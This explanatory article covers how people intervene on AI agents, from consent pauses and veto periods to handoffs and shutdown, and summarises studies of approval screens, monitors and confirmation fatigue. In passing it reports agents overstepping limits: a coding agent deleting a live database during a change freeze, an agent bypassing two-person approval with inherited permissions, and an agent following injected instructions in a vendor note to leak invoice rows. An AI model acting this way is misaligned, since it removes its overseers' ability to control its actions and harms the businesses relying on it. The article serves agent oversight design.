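# Interventions on AI agents, from pausing for consent to handing over control

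## What an intervention on an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer email, operate web browsers and make payments. An intervention is any outside action that changes what the agent may do next or who decides what happens next. Interventions range from asking the user to approve one payment to shutting down the whole system. Many ideas about interventions come from older research on automated machinery, in which engineers have studied since at least the 1970s how to divide a job between a person and a computer.

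*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures of deployed agents, includes two incidents from 2025 that show why the kind of intervention matters. In July, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. A pause before the deletion would have given the founder a chance to refuse it. In the other incident, an Amazon agent called Kiro, which was supposed to fix a software bug, had picked up an engineer's high-level permissions. It skipped the rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. In this case a pause was already in place, but the agent had enough authority, meaning what it could do without anyone's further agreement, to bypass it.

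Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices from a shared mailbox, checks each one against the purchase records and pays it from the company's bank account. One Monday it has forty invoices to process. The twelfth, for £4,200, comes from a regular timber supplier, but the bank account on it differs from the one on file. The supplier may have changed banks, but a common kind of invoice fraud looks the same.

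### How an agent acts

The language model inside the agent only generates text, so it cannot pay anyone itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, here a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, reads the request and passes it on, holds it or rejects it. If the harness passes it on, conventional code contacts the bank. The harness then adds the bank's reply to the conversation and runs the model again.

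Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, runs the tool calls the model makes, returns the results, and repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process in five steps. Forty invoices could easily take a hundred or more passes through the loop, and in each pass there is a gap between the model requesting a call and the application running it.

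Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, formalize the gap between what a model proposes and what is executed. At each step the model generates a proposal *y*, and the harness turns it into an executed action *a*, several actions, or none. The next state of the environment depends on its present state and on *a*. The proposal has no effect of its own, so whoever controls the step from *y* to *a* controls what the agent does to the world, however the model arrived at its proposal. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness built on this principle, in which the model proposes an action and the surrounding software determines whether, how and under what constraints it runs.

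de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, builds the principle into a definition. Software counts as an agent harness only if it includes at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. By that test, a line in the prompt telling the model never to pay a changed account number is not a control. It may well work most of the time. But the model reads that line alongside everything else in front of it, including whatever a fraudster has written on the invoice.

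Some tools, such as web search, are an exception because they run on the model provider's servers. The developer's application usually receives the record of a call only after it has finished. The developer can switch the tool off beforehand, but its harness cannot hold an individual search. It can hold payments because they run through the developer's own code.

### Where an outside party can step in

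Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes five points where a developer can attach checks: before the agent starts, before and after each run of the model, and before and after each tool call. A check can let the step proceed, deny it, cancel it with feedback so that the model tries again, pause it for a person to confirm, or alter its content, for instance by removing a social security number from an outgoing email.

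The decisions available to a check depend on when it runs. It can pause for a person only before a tool call. After the call, the money has already gone, so the check can only let the result through or change what the model sees of it. Most of the interventions that could save the £4,200 therefore have to happen just before the payment runs.

Other interventions sit outside the loop. The company can cancel the credential that the agent uses at the bank, ask the bank to lower the account's payment limit, or end the process on the machine where the agent runs. A limit at the bank works even if the harness has a fault. Checks are software and sometimes fail, so Strands Agents lets the developer choose what happens when one does. By default the whole run ends with an error, but the developer can choose to treat the failure as a denial or to carry on as though the check had passed. Carrying on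 is sensible for a check that only writes a log, but it would be a bad mistake for one that authorises payments.

### Four questions that define an intervention

Product labels are a poor guide here, since "pause", "stop" and "escalate" mean different things in different systems. It helps more to ask four things about any intervention:

- Who decides the next action?
- Does the agent keep its authority?
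- Does the task continue?
- What happens if nobody answers?

The last is the easiest to overlook, and it can reverse what an otherwise identical screen means. For example, a finance clerk might see the message "Payment of £4,200 to a new account", with one button to allow it and another to refuse. In one design, the payment is held until the clerk allows it. In the other, it goes out after two hours unless the clerk refuses it. If the clerk is ill that day, the first design leaves a supplier unpaid, while the second may send the money to a thief.

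The table answers the four questions for eight interventions, in rough order of how much each takes away from the agent.

| Intervention | Who decides the next action | Agent's authority | The task | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | The agent | Unchanged | Continues | The action stands |
| Veto period | The agent, unless a person objects in time | Unchanged | Continues after a delay | The action goes ahead |
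| Consent pause | A person, for this action only | Unchanged | Waits, then continues | The action does not happen |
| Narrower permissions | The agent, within tighter limits | Reduced | Continues where the limits allow | The limits stay |
| Revocation | Nobody, until someone picks up the task | Removed | Stops unfinished | The task stays stopped |
| Handoff to a person | That person | Suspended or removed for this task | Continues in other hands | The task has no one in charge |
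| Handoff to a fixed procedure | Rules written in advance | Suspended or removed for this task | Continues or winds down as written | The procedure runs anyway |
| Shutdown | Nobody | Unusable while the agent is off | Ends | The agent stays off |

With notice after the fact, the agent pays the timber invoice and the clerk gets a message about it. The message changes nothing by itself, but it belongs at the bottom of the range because it lets a person take a stronger step, such as calling the bank. With a veto period, the payment waits in a queue and the clerk learns how long they have to object.

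A consent pause holds the payment until the clerk allows or refuses it, and then the agent moves on to the thirteenth invoice. The pause mechanism in Strands Agents works this way, and the agent resumes only when an answer arrives from outside. Some designs add a time limit. Running out of time must then mean refusal, because if the payment went through without an answer, the consent pause would be a veto period.

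Narrower permissions last beyond the single invoice. If the company restricts the agent to bank accounts already on file, the agent can still pay the other suppliers but not this one. OpenAI offers a cruder version that lets developers limit a request to a subset of the model's tools. The agent could then keep reading invoices but would have no payment tool to call. Users may also want to change such limits later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares research designs with five commercial agents and finds that most of the commercial agents let users keep control over permissions they have already given, while few research systems let users edit or revoke them.

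In a revocation, the company cancels the agent's payment credential. The model can still propose payments, but they all fail. Eleven suppliers have been paid, and nobody yet has the job of paying the other twenty-nine. A handoff to a person gives that job to the clerk, who receives the remaining invoices, the record of what the agent has already done and a way to pay. The company should suspend the agent's authority at the same time, or the clerk and the agent may both pay the same supplier.

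A handoff to a fixed procedure gives the remaining invoices to a script. The script might pay those that match a purchase order and an account on file, set aside the rest and email a list to the finance office. It can't exercise judgement, but it can run when no one is at work. Shutdown ends the agent's process and leaves the invoices in whatever state they were in. If the process ends after a payment but before the agent records it, whoever restarts the job may pay twice.

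So the interventions are ordered by how much the agent loses, which indicates little about how much the company loses. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend a similar gradation to developers, from slowing an agent down and pausing it, through isolating it, to terminating it. They want these mechanisms to operate outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. They do not specify who finishes the work after an agent is interrupted. That omission is harmless if the agent only searches the web, but not if it is halfway through a payment run.

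### Pairs that are easy to confuse

A consent pause and a handoff can begin with the same alert, but the agent chooses the next step after a pause, while the person does after a handoff. If an agent asks a clerk to approve a payment, and the clerk corrects the account number and lets the payment go, the clerk has edited one action and the agent still has the task. Casper and colleagues report that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two modes near this boundary. "User confirmation" asks for a yes or no, and "return of control" lets a person change the parameters or add context before the action runs. Despite its name, the second mode is a handoff only if the person keeps the task afterwards.

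*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent's activity, from takeover, which puts the user in direct control of the environment or of steps in the work. The harness starts a consent pause between actions, at a point the developer chose, but a user can interrupt at any time, including halfway through a bank transfer. The designer therefore has to decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once, finishes the current step or reverses what it has just done. Some stop commands also fail outright.

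Refusing an action leaves the agent's authority intact. When a check in Strands Agents denies a tool call, the model receives the reason and adjusts its approach. The company usually wants this, because the agent drops the timber invoice and continues with the rest. But the agent might instead split the £4,200 into smaller payments that fall below a limit, or try the payment again through another tool, and the refusal wouldn't prevent either. Revoking the agent's access would prevent both, if the company cancels every credential that reaches the account.

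The last pair, asking a question and asking permission, differ more subtly, in where the answer goes. An agent asks a question when it lacks information, such as whether the timber supplier has changed banks, and the answer goes to the model, which interprets it. An agent asks permission when a specific action is ready to run and the harness is holding it, and the answer goes to the harness. If the model writes "Shall I pay this invoice?" in the chat while nothing is holding the payment, it reads like a request for permission. But if the clerk types "no", the model just receives more text to take into account, and the payment tool remains available.

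### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers described arrangements of this kind long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out a scale of ten levels of automation:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out.
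2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
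8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

At level 5 the agent always pauses for consent, at level 6 it gives the human a set period to veto the action, and at level 7 it tells the human afterwards. The scale therefore already distinguishes between treating silence as refusal (level 5) and treating it as permission (level 6). It has no level for taking authority away from the agent partway through a job.

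In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a scale for present-day agents based on five user roles. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An operator runs the job and calls on the agent for help. For example, the clerk pays the invoices and the agent fills in the forms. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point, so the clerk might handle foreign suppliers while the agent handles domestic ones. A consultant gives preferences and direction when the agent asks for them, for example on which suppliers to pay first in a tight month. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a login or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

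The user's options do not increase with each level of the scale. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but, unlike a collaborator, may be unable to take over the work. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels.

The incident study by Wang and colleagues provides some empirical support for this. They sorted their 695 cases into twelve kinds of failure and two bands of autonomy, and all twelve kinds appeared in both bands, but in different forms. In some high-autonomy cases the harm reached people who had never used the agent, and in some nobody could undo the action. They conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, which the deployer fixes in advance. That seems right,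 though the evidence is indirect because they coded publicly reported incidents and did not run one model under two arrangements. The reports also contained too little detail about approval requirements to support more than two bands.

A level describes the normal arrangement of who does what. An intervention is an event that changes what happens under that arrangement, or changes the arrangement itself. If the invoice agent works at the approver level, the consent pause on the timber payment is routine and does not change the level. If the company cancels the payment credential, the agent can at most prepare payments for the clerk to make, so the clerk has become an operator.

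Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention more narrowly, as something always temporary, after which the automated process resumes. For example, a driver might halt a self-parking car while small children pass and then let it continue, or park by hand for a while to keep the wheels off the ground around a tree. The definition excludes emergency shutdown and lasting reconfiguration. It suits a car that parks itself well nearly every time, but it is too narrow for agents with bank access, because the practical choice is often between a temporary hold and a lasting loss of authority, and one word needs to cover both.

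The level also doesn't determine which interventions are available. Two companies might both run invoice agents at the approver level. In the first, the clerk has a button that cancels the payment credential at once. In the second, only the IT department can cancel it, so a clerk who notices a problem before the department opens at nine has to wait.

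## Pausing an agent for consent

When an agent pauses for consent, the person answering sees little more than a message and some buttons. The harness has to stop a running program, save its state, possibly for hours, and apply the answer to the right action.

### From the held call to the resumed task

In the example of the timber invoice with the changed bank account, the model proposes the payment and the harness intercepts the call. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a call that no earlier rule has allowed or refused goes to a function the developer wrote. The function receives the tool's name and arguments, and the agent stays paused until the function returns an answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar sequence. The run records an interruption instead of making the payment, and the application receives the pending request and a saved state. Once the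 application approves or rejects the request, the same run continues from that state.

The harness saves the state because the clerk may not answer for hours or days. Software from LangChain, another maker of tools for building agents, writes the agent's position to storage under an identifier and waits indefinitely. When the clerk answers, the software restarts the whole step instead of resuming at the line where it stopped, so any code before the pause runs again. If the step emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way and then pauses for the clerk, the supplier gets that email before anyone has approved the payment, and gets it again when the clerk answers. LangChain therefore advises developers to put actions that affect anything outside the program after the pause, or to make them safe to repeat.

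Next, the harness shows the request. A message that reads "Pay timber supplier £4,200" omits the most important fact, which is that the account has changed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists showing only the proposed action as a common mistake. It recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors made prominent. For security work, OpenAI recommends showing the exact action and only the context that the reviewer needs to evaluate it.

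The system must then match the answer to the right request. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, gives each request its own identifier, which the answer must include. If three payments are waiting for approval, approving one cannot release another. The protocol also requires that receiving the same answer twice does no harm, so a double click should not pay the supplier twice.

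Before the payment runs, the harness should check that the tool, payee, account and amount still match what the clerk approved, because other software can change the call after the clerk approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check for its automated reviewer, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may deny a call if an add-on changed its input after the review. The facts behind an approval can also change, so LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long wait. If the supplier withdrew the invoice at noon, a payment approved at eleven would send money that the company no longer owes.

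Finally, the harness makes the payment and the agent's loop continues. AG-UI's audit trail for an approved call keeps the agent's proposal, the person's decision with any edits, and the result. From these, an auditor can tell whether a wrong account number came from the agent or the clerk.

### Silence and refusal

When nobody answers a request for consent, AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or a manager, and falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. OpenAI likewise tells developers to refuse if the review times out. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program for long-running jobs, cancels the action when time runs out, and its timer survives a crash. Under AG-UI's rules, an answer that arrives after the deadline produces an error, so the person would have to wait for the agent to ask again.

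Blocking works well for a payment that can wait until tomorrow, but less well when an agent has switched off a server and needs permission to switch it back on. In that case, having a second person who will answer the phone matters more than the deadline.

The agent also needs to distinguish a refusal from silence, which AG-UI records separately. Unlike a refusal, silence from the clerk isn't evidence about the invoice, since the clerk may just be unavailable. If the harness reports both to the model as "refused", the model may treat an honest supplier as a fraudster because the clerk didn't answer.

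When a person refuses, Anthropic asks developers to tell the model why. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests how much a reason helps, using five language models and refusals from rule-checking software, not from people. Without a reason, the agents often made the same call again. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. With reasons, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later completed by meeting the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer first, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

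Giving a reason for a refusal takes little effort and is worth doing, but it recovers few refused actions. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The low recovery rate is not necessarily a failure, because some of the refused actions should never have run. Still, a person who refuses an action should expect that part of the task to go undone, at least with models like these.

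### What people approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 production agents and 26 security plugins as of April. Fifteen of the 21 agents asked for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries such as which folders the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules. Only five of the 59 papers dealt with approval during a task. Another five proposed software that checks each action against the user's original request, which none of the 21 agents did.

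Wang, Li and Tian take this as evidence that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. The evidence was weaker than they thought, because the pattern stopped holding within months. In August, a second AI model replaced the user as the default reviewer on Anthropic's individual and team plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Among other things, that model blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

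*How Agents Ask for Permission*, by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, reports a similar gap between research and products. Only three of the 21 research systems it surveyed relied on the user to judge actions as they came up, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. Michael and Roesner also tested the commercial agents in May and June and found that the agents' settings did not always match their behavior. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permissions covered and offered no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking and had no permissions for the user to set.

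A request for consent can cover a single command, a plan or a wider permission. A single command is the most specific, such as paying a set amount into a particular account immediately, but the clerk sees only one step of a hundred or more.

A plan covers the whole job at once. Claude Code can research a task, write a plan and ask the user to approve it before it edits anything. When approving the plan, the user also chooses who will check the work that follows. The options include review by the second model and approval of each edit by the user. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They probably do, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it wastes little effort when no work has started. A plan that the clerk approves at nine o'clock cannot mention an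 account number that the agent first reads at ten. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to agree on what the agent should try to do, but it works badly for details that emerge later, such as who gets the money.

A wider permission lets the clerk approve a class of actions in advance, such as any payment under £5,000 to an account on file. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which users state a permission in ordinary words, such as access to July's calendar. A language model turns the words into a formal rule, which the user can check and correct before it takes effect. If two rules grant the same access, deleting only one does not revoke that access.

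AWS advises companies to tie each lasting permission to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, to keep it revocable, and to either exclude riskier operations or ask about them again periodically. Even a narrow rule can fail if it is based on a single decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not fit a later one. Lasting permissions are still attractive because people review requests less carefully as they answer more of them.

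The answers a person can give also matter. If a clerk can only say "yes" or "no" to a payment with the wrong account number, they have to refuse it and hope the agent understands why, even when they know the right number. Letting the clerk edit the payment avoids this. In AG-UI's recommended format, edited arguments replace the originals entirely rather than merging with them, so the record contains the whole payment as the clerk approved it. Anthropic's toolkit also lets the person refuse and suggest an alternative, or send the agent a new instruction.

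"Allow always" differs from "yes" because it also approves actions that nobody has seen yet. The first time Claude Code tries to read a file outside the project folder in its automatic mode, the user can allow or refuse the read, and can make either answer apply once or from then on. The agent keeps working after any of these four answers. This seems better than a menu of "yes", "no" and "always allow", where users can stop the questions only by choosing "always allow".

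### What valid consent requires

A person who clicks "Allow" has consented if they understood what the action would do, could have refused without unacceptable consequences, and approved the same action that the harness then executes. The click alone doesn't show that these conditions were met.

Designers may have more control than they realise over how much disruption a refusal causes. Suppose that refusing the timber payment ends the whole run and leaves the 28 invoices after it unpaid. A clerk near the end of the working day will be tempted to allow the payment and hope it is correct. If the agent instead sets the invoice aside and moves on, refusing delays only that payment. The Claude chatbot that Michael and Roesner tested had a similar problem, because a user who objected to its unannounced approvals could stop them only by cutting off the tool entirely.

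*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tests a case in which a command's effect depends on a script. A developer approves a command that saves the current work to a project's history. The project contains a script, of a kind common in software teams, that runs before every save and adds all changed files. The save therefore takes in a file of scratch notes that the developer never meant to include, even though there was no attack and the agent was doing its job.

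In 20 runs with Claude Code, the notes ended up in the history nine times. In eight of those, the agent ran exactly the approved text, and in the other it added a harmless status check. In ten more runs, the agent tried a narrower save, but the harness blocked it because the text did not match the approval. So the check stopped the safer command and allowed the one with the wider effect. The experiment covers one product, in a project that Wang set up for it, with approvals written into the settings beforehand. The rate of nine in 20 doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary work, but the experiment shows that it can happen.

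Refusing would have caused little trouble here, since the save could wait. But the developer didn't fully understand what they were approving, because the request showed the command and not the script. The command's text was the same, but its effect was larger, so whether the harness executed the approved action depends on what counts as the action. Wang also tried binding each approval cryptographically to the tool, the arguments, the session and an expiry time. That made no significant difference, because none of those details had changed. A harness could do better by first running the command on a throwaway copy of the project and listing the files it would save.

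*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that passes even a perfect comparison of this kind. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless.

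If the user agrees, the harness sends exactly that file to exactly that person. Refusing would do little harm, since the auditor can wait a day. But the user doesn't know, and can't tell from the request, that the file contains the rows they wanted to keep in the company. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden recipient, by contrast, is a local violation, which is visible in the request itself. Matching approvals more closely to actions can't catch a cumulative violation, because the reviewer needs the relevant history.

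### The Consent Ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that supplies this history. Behind it, a recorder logs the calls that the agent actually makes and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. A tracker then works out where each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the tracker gives it at least the combined ancestry of all of them:

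*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Here *L* is the set of sources from which a file may be derived. The rule is designed to overcount. If an agent opens the raw rows but uses only their total, *L* for the resulting file still includes the raw rows. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", which means that the record is incomplete.

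The reviewer has to judge whether the transfer breaks the user's original restriction, and does not see the verdict. The screen quotes the restriction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. It also shows a short statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events behind the statement.

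To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's restrictions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, and had up to 12 steps.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second interface added the exact arguments. The chronological log also showed the user's original instructions and every event in order of time. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, organised around the consequence. These are the results that Hossain and colleagues report, with workload scores from a standard questionnaire on which higher means more demanding:

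| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 29 with the ledger. Approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 110 to 103, so people were not simply refusing everything. But the median decision took twice as long with the ledger, or about 22 minutes of a clerk's time for forty invoices instead of 11.

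Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. People made 37 fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. The log accounts for 27 of these, and reorganising the same facts into the ledger accounts for the other ten. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger probably helps more than the log, but with 20 people per interface, the experiment can't rule out that there is no difference. The case for the ledger is a little stronger on speed, since people took about five seconds less per decision than with the log.

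The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The researchers suspect that one short statement compresses such a chain too much, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

Judging requests would mostly be harder in real use. The volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were bad, whereas an invoice clerk might meet one fraud in a thousand payments. The volunteers also had no suppliers waiting for money, so refusing had no consequences for them. The comparison between interfaces may well apply at work too, but the absolute rates probably won't.

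The statements on the ledger were always correct in the experiment, but in real use their accuracy would depend on the monitor, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. With all its information, the monitor caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 when the researchers removed its record of where files came from, and 51 when they hid part of the event log.

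They also let the monitor block actions without a person involved. Without blocking, two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, the numbers fell to six and seven, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Roughly one in ten of the unsafe actions that the models proposed got through, whereas people using the ledger approved one in four. The comparison is loose, and the monitor needs clear restrictions and a complete record. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and send the unknowns to a person, noting what evidence is missing. That seems right, because the clerk then spends half a minute only on requests that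 software cannot settle.

### Faster review and false confidence

A clear summary can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a web-browsing agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions. In an early study of 12 people, one participant had the agent order food. The trace listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

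The researchers then designed a new display. It listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people used both displays to judge whether finished answers were correct. They took an average of 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The samples are small and the uncertainty intervals are wide, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero.

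In the Consent Ledger experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This result probably differs from the browser study's because the summaries came from different sources. The ledger's statements were based on an independent record and were all true. The ticks in the browser study followed the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even if the agent mistakenly counted a requirement as met. This explanation is uncertain because the tasks also differed. People approved pending actions in the Consent Ledger experiment and checked finished answers in the browser study. Hossain and colleagues did not show anyone a false statement, and they say a study that does so is needed next.

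For the timber invoice, the clerk would therefore do better to see the account number on file beside the one on the invoice, both taken directly from the company's records, with a note that the new number comes only from the invoice. This would be more useful than the agent's green tick beside the words "supplier verified".

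## Confirmation fatigue

Confirmation fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more requests for approval. A clerk supervising the invoice agent might read the first request of the morning line by line, but click "Allow" on the thirtieth as soon as the window opens. Because confirmation fatigue is a change in one person over time, a single careless approval is not evidence of it.

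The idea comes from older research on warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent windows out of habit when the windows look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends heavily on their design. Doctors call a similar problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software raises so many warnings about drug interactions, most of them safe to ignore, that doctors get used to dismissing them and may then dismiss a serious one.

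### Other reasons for approving a bad request

A person can read a request carefully and still not know what the action will do. In the Consent Ledger experiment, people approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt. Each person made only 12 decisions, which is probably too few to cause much fatigue. Showing people the relevant history cut the approval rate by more than half, which suggests they were still reading.

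People may also trust the agent too much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, or misread the evidence when they had it.

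This kind of trust changes with evidence about the agent. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Fatigue can affect even a clerk who distrusts the agent, because there are too many requests to read.

Finally, approving quickly can be reasonable. If thirty invoices have all been correct and the bank can reverse a mistaken payment, the clerk has good reason to spend less time on the thirty-first. Several interviewees described adjusting their effort to the stakes like this. A tired clerk and a sensible one may produce identical records until a bad request arrives, so a test of fatigue needs to include bad requests at known points.

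### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study using Claude Code. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its reviewing model, which can judge actions in place of the user.

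The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The model blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the model allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers therefore added very little to the model's screening. If they had reviewed only the 116 commands it allowed, and had made the same decisions about them, they would have stopped six.

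Testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. A decline of that size is consistent with confirmation fatigue, but the testers were already missing about 83% near the start. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. By this rough calculation, the decline accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4%.

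Fatigue may explain more than that if the testers were already fatigued before the experiment. A professional tester may have clicked through thousands of similar prompts at work, and that habit would produce a low rate from the first minute. The experiment cannot separate this from other causes, such as not understanding the command or not caring about somebody else's test environment.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the late group. Randomizing the moment of the swap would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose it.

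The test setting could have biased the results in either direction. The testers had no database to lose, which probably made them less careful than a real owner. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped. The volunteers in the Consent Ledger experiment did better with a conventional prompt, but judging requests was their only job. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw one bad request among many, which is closer to ordinary work.

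Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures in the announcement that made the reviewing model the default, a change that lets its agents run longer without stopping. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, and a selection of obvious ones would favor the model. It also omits how many harmless commands each reviewer refused in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

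These concerns apply more to the model's 89% than to the testers' 13.6%, because obvious commands should have been easier for people too. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who often writes about attacks on agents, accepted the conclusion about fatigue but pointed out that the model still missed 11%. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the model was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, though the later experiment suggests that few people do.

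Evidence from real projects is consistent with these findings. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewing model. However, the study did not randomly assign people to the two arrangements, so the groups may have been doing different work.

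### Approval rates in real use

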